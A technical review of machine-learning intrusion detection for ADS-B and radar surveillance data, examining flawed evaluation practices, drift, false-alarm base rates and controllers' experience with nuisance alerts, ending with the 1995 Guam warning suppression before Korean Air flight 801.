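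If the scores are roughly normally distributed, fewer than 0.3% of normal windows should exceed the limit of three standard deviations. The detector flagged 1.1% of windows on normal flights from Europe, America and Australia. Chevrot and colleagues suggest adding limits at four or five standard deviations to separate serious alarms from marginal ones. Most of the false alarms they examined barely crossed the three-deviation limit, while the score for the diverted flight reached almost five times it.

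### Training on labelled attacks

A classifier learns from examples that already carry the right answer. Its last layer turns the network's output z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If the network's raw score z is 2.2, its output p is 0.90, and a detector with a limit of 0.5 raises an alarm. During training, the network receives a penalty of −ln(p) for each attack and −ln(1 − p) for each harmless case. For an output of 0.90, the penalty is 0.11 if the case is an attack and 2.30 if it is harmless, so training strongly discourages confident mistakes. The output is usually described as a probability, but it reflects the mix of cases in training, where half may be attacks, a far higher share than in any control centre's traffic.

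This design can learn to tell an attack from an odd but harmless manoeuvre if the training examples include enough of both, but examples of attacks are hard to get. In *A Machine Learning Approach for the Detection of Injection Attacks on ADS-B*, Price, Ould Slimane and colleagues took one hour of OpenSky messages from within 50 kilometres of New York's John F. Kennedy airport and wrote programs to generate false ones. This gave them 7,978 genuine samples and 9,612 false ones. Their best classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.76% and missed 1.10% of the attacks. They calculated the 99.05% "detection rate" they report with the formula for accuracy.

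Price and colleagues used signal strength and Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, as two of their inputs. Both could help expose a forger on the ground. However, the researchers calculated them from formulas, using an assumed transmitter power and antenna, so the test provides little evidence of how a real forger's signal would look at a real receiver.

Ahmed (2025), in *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection*, used a much larger set, with 180,716 normal messages and 163,490 malicious ones covering nine types of attack. The best of three networks reached 98% accuracy. But the normal messages came from OpenSky and all of the malicious ones from OpenScope, an air traffic simulator, so a classifier could score well just by learning to tell simulated messages from real ones. It would then be useless against a forger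 who copied real traffic. A fairer test would use simulated messages for both normal traffic and attacks, or create the malicious messages by altering real ones.

Pirolley and colleagues trained a classifier without using any examples of attacks. Their network uses about two minutes of a flight, its take-off, a map of the area and the distances to nearby airports to classify the aircraft as an airliner, a light aircraft or a helicopter. The detector then compares the result with the type registered for the identity in the message. If a light aircraft transmits the identity of an ambulance helicopter, the two should not match. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time on low-level traffic around Toulouse, but most of its errors confused light aircraft with helicopters, the distinction needed in this example. The method also cannot detect an attacker who uses the identity of another aircraft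 of the same type.

To detect replayed flights, which Landzaat and colleagues doubted that models of normal traffic could catch, the same researchers abandoned neural networks. They reduce each flight to a pattern of small left and right turns and look for that pattern in a database of past flights. This usually takes about a minute of data and works even if the attacker has moved or rotated the recording. The method identified 98% of replays in their test set. Their argument that it never raises a false alarm is harder to accept. Nearly straight stretches count as a match for a turn in either direction, and aircraft on the same airway fly many of them, so a genuine flight could match an earlier one.

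### Combining the two: Ngamboé and colleagues

A developer can also train on normal traffic first and labelled attacks afterwards. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, did this with two kinds of network. One was a transformer, which compares each report with every report in the sequence, including itself, so 50 reports require 2,500 comparisons and 100 require 10,000. The other was an extended LSTM, or xLSTM, which processes reports in order like a standard LSTM but has a larger memory and more flexible control over what the memory keeps.

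Ngamboé and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the radio channel and can suppress genuine messages, so that the controller receives only the altered ones. Their data came from OpenSky, at one report every 10 seconds. After grouping the reports into flights and discarding incomplete ones, they had three sets from different days.

They pre-trained each network on the first set, all normal traffic, to predict the next report from the ones before it. To fine-tune it, they replaced the prediction layer with one that outputs the probability of an attack, kept the rest of what it had learned, and continued training on the second set. This produced four classifiers of each kind, one each for false altitudes, false speeds, false headings and normal traffic. Each classifier read sequences of 50 reports. In the final test, on the third set, all four scored every sequence, and the sequence took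 the label of the classifier that gave the highest probability.

With each successive report, an attack added another 82 feet to the reported altitude, 1.9 knots to the ground speed or one degree to the heading, so the tenth report was wrong by 820 feet, 19 knots or 10 degrees. Half the flights given to each classifier contained the attack it was meant to detect. The other half were normal or contained one of the other attacks.

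In the final test, the xLSTM reached an F1-score of 0.989 with a false-alarm rate of 0.012, and the transformer reached 0.943 with 0.056. The paper does not explain how it combined four classes into a single false-alarm rate, so 1.2% may not be exactly the share of normal sequences that the xLSTM flagged. Ngamboé and colleagues also compared several detectors on the simpler task of separating normal from altered messages:

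| Detector | F1-score | False-alarm rate as printed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 0.698 | 0.511 |
| Decision tree | 0.854 | 0.143 |
| Random forest | 0.889 | 0.119 |
| Autoencoder | 0.891 | 0.012 |
| Transformer | 0.920 | 0.087 |
| xLSTM | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The autoencoder's false-alarm rate is almost certainly a misprint. The same table gives it a precision of 0.890 and a recall of 0.901. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, those figures imply a false-alarm rate of

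0.901 × (1 − 0.890) ÷ 0.890 ≈ 0.11

The printed false-alarm rate cannot be right even if the test data contained unequal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of attacks detected, here 90.1%, and the share of harmless cases passed, which would be 98.8% if the printed rate were correct. Accuracy would then have to lie between those two figures, but the paper reports 89.3%. The error matters because the paper credits the autoencoder with the lowest false-alarm rate, but with the corrected figure, the xLSTM has the lowest.

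The xLSTM clearly did best at this task, but the reason is uncertain. Ngamboé and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to pre-training, but they did not test an xLSTM without it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the network itself. They also compare their detectors' F1-scores of 0.989 and 0.987 for false speeds with 0.939 for Chevrot and colleagues' autoencoder. This comparison favours the newer detectors because the autoencoder was trained on normal flights and tested on an attack absent from its training data, while the xLSTM and the transformer were trained on the same kind of speed change used to test them, growing by the same 1.9 knots. The xLSTM's F1-score fell to 0.910 on a kind of attack missing from its training.

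The attacks may have been easy to catch with simple consistency rules, because each one altered a single field. An altitude that rises by 82 feet every 10 seconds implies a climb of about 490 feet a minute, but the vertical rate in the same messages would still be that of the real aircraft, perhaps zero. A false speed would likewise differ from the speed implied by successive positions, by 95 knots at the fiftieth report. Jansen and colleagues' hand-written rules already included a check of speed and heading against position. Ngamboé and colleagues compared their networks only with other learned detectors, so their results show that the xLSTM beats other networks but not whether it beats a few such rules.

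The paper also does not give the number of false reports the networks need before they raise an alarm. A sequence of fifty reports at 10-second intervals spans more than eight minutes, but the altitude error passes 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation, at the thirteenth false report, two minutes after the first. The networks might well recognise the attack from a sequence that is mostly normal and has just begun to drift. The xLSTM then took another 7.26 seconds to process its input, compared with 2.1 seconds for the transformer.

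### Radar traffic on the ground network

An intruder on the ground network could also alter radar data, which the detectors above don't use. There is much less research on radar data, partly because volunteers can record ADS-B with a cheap receiver, but only a provider can supply its internal radar feed.

In France, *Characterizing Radar Network Traffic* (de Riberolles, Song and colleagues, 2020) measured normal ASTERIX traffic from radars and found a trend in how it changes. The researchers then injected a spoofing attack, in which one machine impersonates another to alter data, and detected it with an LSTM. They intended the detector for a security appliance, a dedicated device that monitors the network. They describe the work in their subtitle as a first step, and they tested the detector on one kind of attack, which they had created themselves.

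Radar traffic suits this method because a rotating antenna produces reports in a regular cycle. For example, a radar might turn once every five seconds and report about 60 aircraft on each turn, with the number rising slowly during the morning. A network that has learned this pattern would predict roughly 60 reports for the next turn, so 75 would stand out. An intruder who altered 10 of the 60 reports without adding any would leave the count unchanged, so the detector would also need to look at the positions inside the messages to catch the change.

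de Riberolles, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection for ICS Based on Deep Learning*, developed the idea into an LSTM autoencoder. They argue that signatures of known attacks are of little use here, because nobody knows much about which anomalies to expect. They built the detector mainly on French civil radar data and then tried it on public monitoring data from industrial control systems. It could detect anomalies in predictable time series, and its detection rate was higher on average than that of traditional methods. An average can hide individual datasets where the older methods did better, and a higher detection rate is worth having only if false alarms don't rise with it. The word "predictable" is a real restriction as well. Radar rotation is predictable, but a thunderstorm that sends 30 aircraft around it is much less so.

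The same difficulty affects thresholds, since a limit that suits a quiet night may be too tight at noon. The bibliography *Theobald de Riberolles* lists another 2022 paper by de Riberolles, on adaptive thresholds for radar data streams. A threshold that adjusts to traffic should produce fewer false alarms when conditions change, though a patient attacker might be able to raise it gradually.

Water treatment is the closest industrial parallel, and in some ways an easier case. If a tank has a floor area of two square metres and gains 10 litres a second, its level must rise by five millimetres a second. A forged level reading that stays flat is inconsistent with the flow meters, and a network trained on normal operation can learn many such relationships between sensors. Air traffic has fewer fixed relationships to learn, since aircraft come and go and controllers change their routes. Mieden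 and Beltman applied learned detection to the network traffic of a modern treatment facility, tested it on 36 recorded attacks and reported a high success rate. Recorded attacks are better evidence than false values added to a file afterwards, and air traffic research has nothing comparable. On some datasets, though, detectors for industrial systems miss more than three anomalies in ten.

### Detectors in service

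None of these papers documents a learned detector in service or on trial at an air navigation service provider. De Riberolles and colleagues had real data from the French civil radar system, but they do not report running a detector in a control centre.

Pirolley and colleagues came closest to a trial. They streamed real flight messages through their aircraft-type classifier and published their detectors as a Python library, which takes in each second's ADS-B messages and returns them with any suspicious ones marked. The work, funded by France's defence procurement agency, shows that the software can handle data resembling a live feed, but the paper doesn't describe any controllers or engineers using the software to make decisions.

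A provider that wanted to go further could start with recorded traffic instead of live traffic. Chevrot and colleagues helped develop FDI-T, a testing tool that lets air traffic specialists alter recorded messages and play them back into real surveillance systems. Connecting a detector to such a system would test it with the provider's own equipment and message formats.

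## Why test scores may not carry over to a working control centre

Without published results from a learned detector in service, the case for using one rests almost entirely on test scores. Those scores depend on researchers' choices, such as which attacks to include, where to get the harmless traffic and how long after training to run the test. Several studies have changed one of these choices and measured the effect on the score. Most of them used water plants, gas pipelines and other industrial systems, which, unlike aviation, have public recordings of attacks.

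### Attacks that researchers make themselves

Ngamboé and colleagues' final test used equal shares of normal traffic and each of their three kinds of simulated attack, so about three-quarters of the sequences contained an attack. A detector's precision on such a mixture is a poor predictor of its precision in service.

Industrial datasets contain fewer attacks, but still far too many to be realistic. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and found that two public datasets dominate the field. Attacks make up 22% of the one from a miniature gas pipeline and 12% of the one from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore.

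A single attack can also dominate the score. One long attack accounts for 63% of all the attack data in SWaT, so a detector that caught only that attack would score 63%. When Lamberts and colleagues reran several published detectors, one neural network missed that attack and got a poor detection rate, although it caught most of the others.

Researchers also decide how hard their attacks are to detect. Jansen and colleagues tested their detector on aircraft that false satellite signals had led off course. It missed far more of those that were 1 degree off than of those that were 5 degrees off. Testing only the larger deviation would have made the detector look much better.

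### Recognising the recording instead of the attack

Developers often shuffle all their data and hold back part of it for the test. Two reports from the same flight, ten seconds apart, are nearly identical. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the detector has been trained on something very close to the right answer. Lamberts and colleagues describe a study whose developers shuffled the gas pipeline's network packets this way, so the training data probably included examples of every attack. With flight data, developers can avoid most of the problem by keeping all of a flight's reports in the same set and testing on another day's traffic, as Ngamboé and colleagues did.

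However, a clean split doesn't remove every clue. Many industrial datasets consist of one recording of normal operation and another that the researchers made while attacking the system. If the equipment was running differently on the two occasions, a detector can score well just by recognising which recording the data came from. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

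Ozbek and colleagues used ProvICS, a testbed in which industrial controllers run a simulated chemical reactor. One recording covers 52 hours of normal operation, and another covers 21 hours and contains 32 attack actions. The data include activity on the supervisory computer, activity on the controllers, network commands and physical measurements such as the reactor's sensor readings. The researchers trained an isolation forest for each kind of data on the first 70% of the normal recording. They then compared each forest's scores for the attack periods with its scores for two sets of harmless periods. The first set was the rest of the normal recording, and the second came from the attack recording, leaving out at least five minutes around each attack. The detectors and the attacks stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the harmless data.

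Their measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the alarm limit changes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack period scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When the harmless periods came from the attack recording, the AUC fell by roughly 0.15 to 0.18 for the physical measurements and by 0.4 to 0.54 for the other three kinds of data. The detector that combined those three had the largest drop, 0.54, in tests with five-second periods. An AUC can't exceed 1, so this detector scored at most 0.46. It could not tell an attack from a harmless period in the same recording, however well it had separated the two recordings.

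The scores from before the first attack make this explanation much more convincing. The detectors for the computers and the network already separated the two recordings with an AUC of 0.944 to 0.998, so they were reacting to something about the second recording that was unrelated to any labelled attack.

The change also reversed the ranking of evidence sources. Network commands looked best when the harmless data came from a separate recording, but physical measurements were best when it came from the same recording as the attacks. A provider that relied on the usual comparison might therefore have bought the wrong detector.

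Ozbek and colleagues could not establish what made the recordings differ. Some of the supposedly quiet periods may also have contained after-effects of attacks, which would exaggerate the drop, but leaving out 15 minutes around each attack instead of five hardly changed it. They also made 12 comparisons on HAI, another industrial dataset, where the difference ranged from a fall of 0.066 to a rise of 0.064. The problem is therefore serious in some datasets and negligible in others, so researchers have to check for it each time.

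Most ADS-B researchers create attacks by adding false values to real flights, so the attacks and the normal traffic are in the same recording. In Ahmed's dataset, however, the malicious messages come from a simulator.

Ozbek and colleagues also found that long alarms can make a detector look much better than it is. When they combined all four kinds of data, 96.3% of the attacks overlapped with an alarm. But the detector raised only 1.3 alarms on average, and the longest lasted 3.8 hours and covered several attacks. When each alarm counted for only one attack, the detection rate fell to 12.3%. The detector was also in alarm for 93% to 95% of the time outside the attacks, although they had set the limit so that 1.4% of normal training periods would exceed it. Even if some of that time contained after-effects of the attacks, an engineer would have learned almost nothing from the alarm.

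### Attacks missing from the training data

In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) retested three published detectors for the gas pipeline: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between attacks and normal traffic; and an LSTM that reads each sequence in both directions. The pipeline data contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. Kus and colleagues removed one type or category from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured how many of the removed attacks they still found.

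The random forest detected 97.8% of malicious commands that changed the pipeline's settings when its training data included every category, but only 2.2% when those commands were left out of training. For commands that changed the state of the equipment, the same omission reduced the LSTM's detection rate from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only precision would have missed both drops.

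Some attacks remained easy to find. The random forest and the LSTM still caught almost 100% of attacks that used malicious function codes, which are instructions that never appear in the pipeline's normal traffic, although the support vector machine caught only 54.1%. The detectors also tended to recognise false pressure readings with absurd values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, even without training on them. They did much worse on readings within the normal range, such as 7.52. The detectors therefore carried over best to attacks that hardly needed machine learning, because an engineer could quickly have written a list of permitted codes and a pressure limit to catch them.

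Kus and colleagues also trained the detectors on one attack category at a time. The detectors mostly recognised that category and closely related ones, as a signature detector would. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) reports a similar result from SWaT. A neural network trained on labelled examples caught over 99.93% of known attacks without a false alarm but could not detect new ones.

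The aviation evidence is less discouraging but much more limited. Ngamboé and colleagues tested their detectors on one attack that was absent from the training data. The attack set an aircraft's ground speed to zero and briefly froze its position.

| | xLSTM, known attacks | xLSTM, new attack | Transformer, known attacks | Transformer, new attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1-score | 0.989 | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.832 |
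| False-alarm rate | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Share of attacks missed, as printed | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.080 |

An F1-score of 0.910 on an unfamiliar attack is respectable, and far better than the worst pipeline result. But an airliner cannot hover, so a minimum-speed rule for aircraft in flight would catch this attack at once. The test doesn't show how well the xLSTM would detect an unfamiliar attack that kept every value plausible.

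The tripling of the false-alarm rate is puzzling. The rate depends only on harmless cases, so adding a new attack should not change it if the harmless flights stay the same. Perhaps the second test used different flights, or perhaps Ngamboé and colleagues averaged the rate over all the classes and counted some attacks mistaken for other attacks as false alarms. The share of attacks missed is also unclear, because the xLSTM's recall of 0.912 on the new attack implies a share of 0.088, not 0.056. A provider would need clearer definitions of both rates before using them to estimate its workload.

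Attackers who learn how a detector works can lower its detection rate, so Raman and colleagues recommend testing its resistance to deliberate manipulation as well as its accuracy.

### When normal traffic changes

Drift is a change in normal traffic after training that makes a learned detector less accurate. Airlines open new routes and change schedules between summer and winter, and engineers replace radars and network equipment. A routine change such as the switch from copper to fibre that L3Harris described after the November outage could alter message timing without any intruder.

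There is little direct evidence of how much drift affects intrusion detectors in aviation. *Aeolus* (2025) measures its effect on flight-delay prediction, a different task that also depends on traffic patterns. It compares models trained on data from March to August 2020, including the worst months of the pandemic, with models trained only on July and August. In tests on September and October, leaving out the worst months raised the AUC by 0.023 and accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. That is a modest effect for such an extreme disruption, and part of it may have come from using more recent data.

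A change of location can matter much more. When Chevrot and colleagues tried an isolation forest on normal flights around the world, it flagged nearly a third of the windows. A provider therefore can't assume that a detector that worked in another airspace will work in its own.

Interference with satellite navigation is harder to handle because it changes normal traffic in ways that resemble an attack. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) presents a method that uses sudden inconsistencies in reported aircraft positions to detect interference. A detector trained before interference reached a region would probably flag many of the affected aircraft. Retraining it on the disturbed traffic would reduce the alarms, but the detector might then accept similar jumps in forged data.

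The same difficulty arises with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their positions. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) argues that learned detectors are limited by the patterns in their training data and give little indication of whether an anomaly comes from interference with satellite navigation, a ship's own sensors or a communication fault. Most of the studies it discusses examine one ship at a time, but wide-area interference affects many at once. Comparing neighbouring aircraft should therefore help a detector distinguish regional interference from a fault on a single aircraft.

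The clearest measurements of drift come from SWaT. In the 2015 data, the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 millimetres. During an exercise in 2020, the operators let it range from 250 to 1,000 millimetres, and a detector trained on the older data raised false alarms. One of the plant's valves had also aged and took 12 to 15 seconds to open or close, up from 7 to 9 seconds in 2015, which caused more false alarms. Raman and colleagues recommend monitoring for such changes automatically and retraining the detector when they appear.

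Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, propose a simple way to notice drift. Their detector gives each ten-second period t an anomaly score s, and they look at how much the score has risen since the previous period:

c = max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

Engineers calculate c for a stretch of normal operation and set the alarm limit so that only one period in 1,000 reaches it. Each period lasts 10 seconds, so the detector should raise a false alarm about once every three hours. If alarms start to arrive every ten minutes and the engineers find no attack, normal operation has probably changed, which the F1-score from the original test cannot show.

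Looking only at sudden rises makes the detector less sensitive to slow changes in the plant, but it would also make it less sensitive to attacks that build up slowly, like the ones Ngamboé and colleagues simulated. The expected rate of false alarms holds only while new data resemble the data the engineers used to set the limit. They could raise the limit whenever alarms became too frequent, but each increase might cause the detector to miss some real attacks.

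### How common these faults are

Lamberts and colleagues reviewed papers on industrial intrusion detection published up to 2021 and found that researchers rarely gave readers enough information to judge a detector.

| Among 609 papers | Number |
|---|---:|
| Tested on a single dataset | 509 |
| Gave no numerical measure of performance | 157 |
| Reported how long detection took | 48 |
| Gave an obvious link to their code | 21 |

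Only a third of the papers used any public dataset, though the proportion was rising. On average, researchers compared a new detector with 0.5 others, when they could have compared it with at least six that shared a dataset and a measure. Of the 265 papers that reported recall (the share of attacks detected), at least a fifth gave no figure affected by false alarms, so their readers could not tell whether high recall came from good detection or from constant alarms.

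These counts don't measure how common leakage is or how often researchers test on unseen attacks, because the review concentrated on datasets, measures and comparisons. But they suggest that many such problems would go unnoticed, because without the code or the data, nobody else can repeat the test with one category of attack left out.

The review also includes an experiment in which Lamberts and colleagues ran five published detectors on SWaT, including one that only checks whether values stay within simple limits. This simple detector came first on three measures that take the timing of alarms into account. The choice of measure also mattered a great deal. On one of the newer measures, a program that raised alarms at random half the time beat two of the published detectors.

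### What a convincing test would contain

Some learned detectors do carry over to new conditions. *RadArnomaly* (2021) describes a detector for manipulated radar data, which is close to what a provider would need on its ground network. Its developers trained it on three radar systems and tested it on another without retraining. One new radar is a small sample, but few aviation studies have tested a detector on any system it wasn't trained on.

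Training on normal traffic alone is another partial answer, since a detector that has never seen an attack can't come to depend on particular types of attack. However, this usually leads to more false alarms. When Raman and colleagues tried four such methods on SWaT, between 35% and 64% of the alarms were false. A detector that predicted each flow meter and water level from its own past readings did much better, catching about 99.91% of anomalies in those components without a false alarm. But because it treated each sensor separately, it could miss a stealthy attack that showed only in the relationship between sensors.

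Better test methods already exist, and some cost very little. Any team with labelled attacks can repeat Kus and colleagues' experiment by leaving out one type at a time. Ozbek and colleagues' comparison needs only some quiet periods from the recording that contains the attacks. For a detector meant for a control centre, a convincing test would go further:

- The test data would come from a radar site or region that the developers had not used, and from months after training. They would include a change of season, bad weather and at least one equipment change. The quiet periods would come from the same days as the attacks.
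- Attacks would be rare. A handful of them spread over weeks of continuous traffic would show how the detector behaves on an ordinary Tuesday. The traffic should also contain real faults and satellite interference, because both Raman and colleagues and Ozbek and colleagues identify telling attacks from faults as an unsolved problem.
- A red team, meaning specialists who play the attacker, would design the attacks without telling the developers what they were. The developers would fix the detector and its alarm limit before the test and could not adjust either afterwards.
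- The same data would go through simple checks, including the tracker's chi-square test, limits on speed and climb, and a comparison with radar. The learned detector would have to improve on their results without adding too many false alarms.
- The results would count attacks and not messages, with each alarm credited to one attack. They would also give the delay before each detection and the share of quiet time that the detector spent in alarm.

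A replay tool such as FDI-T could handle much of this testing, so keeping the test independent may be harder than running it. The provider would have to give the developers months of internal radar data, but withhold the red team's plans and the data from the test period.

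## How many alarms would be false, and what false alarms cost

Even a detector that passed such a test could raise more false alarms than its operators could handle. The number of false alarms depends mainly on the amount of harmless traffic, and the share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. A national surveillance system handles a huge amount of harmless traffic and, according to public evidence, faces almost no attacks.

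### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness. The fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, came out a year later and begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, along with 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.

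The same arithmetic applies to a detector. Suppose it examines N cases and a share B of them are attacks. If its detection rate is d, it raises d × B × N real alarms. The remaining (1 − B) × N cases are harmless, and with a false-alarm rate of f they produce f × (1 − B) × N false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = dB ÷ (dB + f(1 − B))

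When attacks are rare, 1 − B is almost 1, and precision depends on the ratio of f to dB. If the false-alarm rate is 100 times the base rate, precision is at most about 1%, even if the detector catches every attack.

Axelsson applied this to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in a million. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needed a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. Several detectors of the time had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than that.

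The target rests on the judgement that people lose faith in a detector when half its alarms are false. Axelsson based this judgement on studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, and acknowledged that nobody had tested it for intrusion detection.

### A day of American air traffic

The example below estimates how many alarms a learned detector would raise if it monitored all the flights that the FAA handles in a day. It makes these assumptions:

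- There are 44,000 flights, close to GAO's figure, and each lasts two hours.
- The detector judges each flight in separate windows of 500 seconds, so a flight has 14 complete windows and the day has 616,000.
- The detection rate is 0.99 and the false-alarm rate is 0.012, as in the final test of the xLSTM by Ngamboé and colleagues.
- Attackers alter the data in 10 windows. This number is invented and probably too high.

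| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacked | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 615,990 | about 7,390 |

About one in 750 alarms (0.13%) is real. If the alarms were spread evenly over the FAA's 22 en route centres, each centre would get one about every four minutes and would wait more than two days for a real one.

For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 9.9 a day. That requires a false-alarm rate of 9.9 ÷ 615,990, or about 0.000016, which is 750 times lower than the rate in the test. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because catching every attacked window would add only one real alarm every ten days. If the 10 attacked windows came once a year instead of once a day, staff would face about 2.7 million false alarms a year at the test's false-alarm rate.

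The number of false alarms also depends on the length of the window. Chevrot and colleagues' detector flagged 1.1% of normal windows, slightly less than the 1.2% above, but its windows last one minute, so the same traffic would fill 5.28 million of them and produce about 58,000 false alarms. A provider comparing two detectors should therefore ask how many false alarms each would produce per day on the provider's own traffic.

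Small tests can't show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 1,000 flights without a false alarm, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or 132 flights a day in this example. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.000016 would take about 190,000 harmless windows without an alarm. American traffic produces that many in under eight hours, but one quiet morning would not include the storms and equipment changes that cause false alarms.

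### Grouping the alarms and adding a second check

An analyst would probably investigate a flight once, however many alarms it raised. If false alarms strike windows at random, the share of normal flights with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁴ ≈ 0.16

That is about 6,840 flights, so grouping reduces the work by only 7%. Grouping would help much more if the alarms clustered, as they might if a faulty transponder triggered an alarm in every window of a flight. If all the false alarms clustered this way, they would come from only about 530 flights. The real figure is probably between the two, but none of the published tests gives it.

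Grouping also merges the real alarms. If all 10 attacked windows belong to one aircraft, the analyst has one real case among roughly 6,840, a lower share than before grouping.

Waiting for a second or third alarm on the same flight would remove far more false alarms, if false alarms occur at random. About 520 normal flights a day would have two or more, and only about 25 three or more. However, three windows last 25 minutes, and a faulty transponder would pass this filter as easily as an attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", but controllers may have only minutes before a false position affects aircraft separation.

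A second check could work faster. Suppose the provider compares each flagged aircraft with radar, and the comparison wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 7,390 false alarms become 74. Precision rises to about 12%, assuming the radar check confirms every real attack. Another independent check with the same error rate would leave less than one false alarm a day.

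The two checks' errors may well be related, though. Faulty navigation equipment on an aircraft can cause a neural network to flag its reports and also make its reported position differ from the radar position. If such faults caused just a tenth of the detector's false alarms, and the radar check confirmed all of those, about 740 would get through, plus 67 of the others, and precision would be 1.2%. A provider can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same recorded traffic and counting how often they are wrong together.

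People also make mistakes when they act as a second check on alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 staff of one security operations centre judged real alarms and got 83% of the decisions right, but they rarely gave a correct justification. That accuracy is respectable for difficult work, but the 17% error rate is far above 1%.

### Controllers already live with false alerts

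Air traffic controllers have worked for decades with an alarm that is often wrong, the conflict alert. It projects each aircraft's track forward and warns the controller if two aircraft are about to get too close. It can go off when the controller has already dealt with the problem, for instance by telling one of the pilots to level off.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centres were nuisances. At facilities handling traffic around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The estimates depend partly on how long the alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so a valid alert that a controller missed could have counted as a nuisance. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* similarly found that controllers did not respond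 to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

False alerts might lead controllers to ignore real ones too, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar recordings of 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. They noted whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

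Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or to respond late, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

This is good evidence that skilled people can work with an alarm that is wrong about half the time, so Axelsson's limit may be too strict for controllers. It is much weaker evidence that they could work with the detector in the example, because the comparison covered only five facilities and 47% of alarms being false is very different from 99.87%. More importantly, the controllers were already watching for conflicts themselves and could check an alert by looking at the two aircraft. A well-made false track looks like any other track, so the controller has little to check the alarm against.

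An experiment with student pilots did find a cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), the students did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the share of false alerts rose, the students complied with the warnings less and did better at the flying task, presumably because they paid less attention to the alerts.

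Even a system that raises few alarms can be wrong about most of them. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Of the 315 alerts, about one a day, 313 were false, partly because the system combined positions from different sensors without aligning them properly. A similar misalignment could affect an intrusion detector that compares ADS-B with radar.

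### The warning that the FAA switched off at Guam

The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. At Guam, it produced so many nuisance warnings that in 1993 FAA staff prepared new settings to suppress them. The settings took effect in February 1995 and blocked every warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar, so the system worked only between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.

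The FAA described the change as temporary. Its evaluators noticed in July 1995 that the warning was off but recorded this as "informational", which required no action. They didn't mention it in their next evaluation, in April 1997.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on a night approach to Guam and hit a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), ran a simulation with the original settings and found that the warning would have gone off 64 seconds before impact (*Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801*, 2000). That was long enough for the radar controller to call the tower and for the tower to warn the crew in time to avoid the hill. A separate, cruder warning on another display did go off, but only six seconds before the crash.

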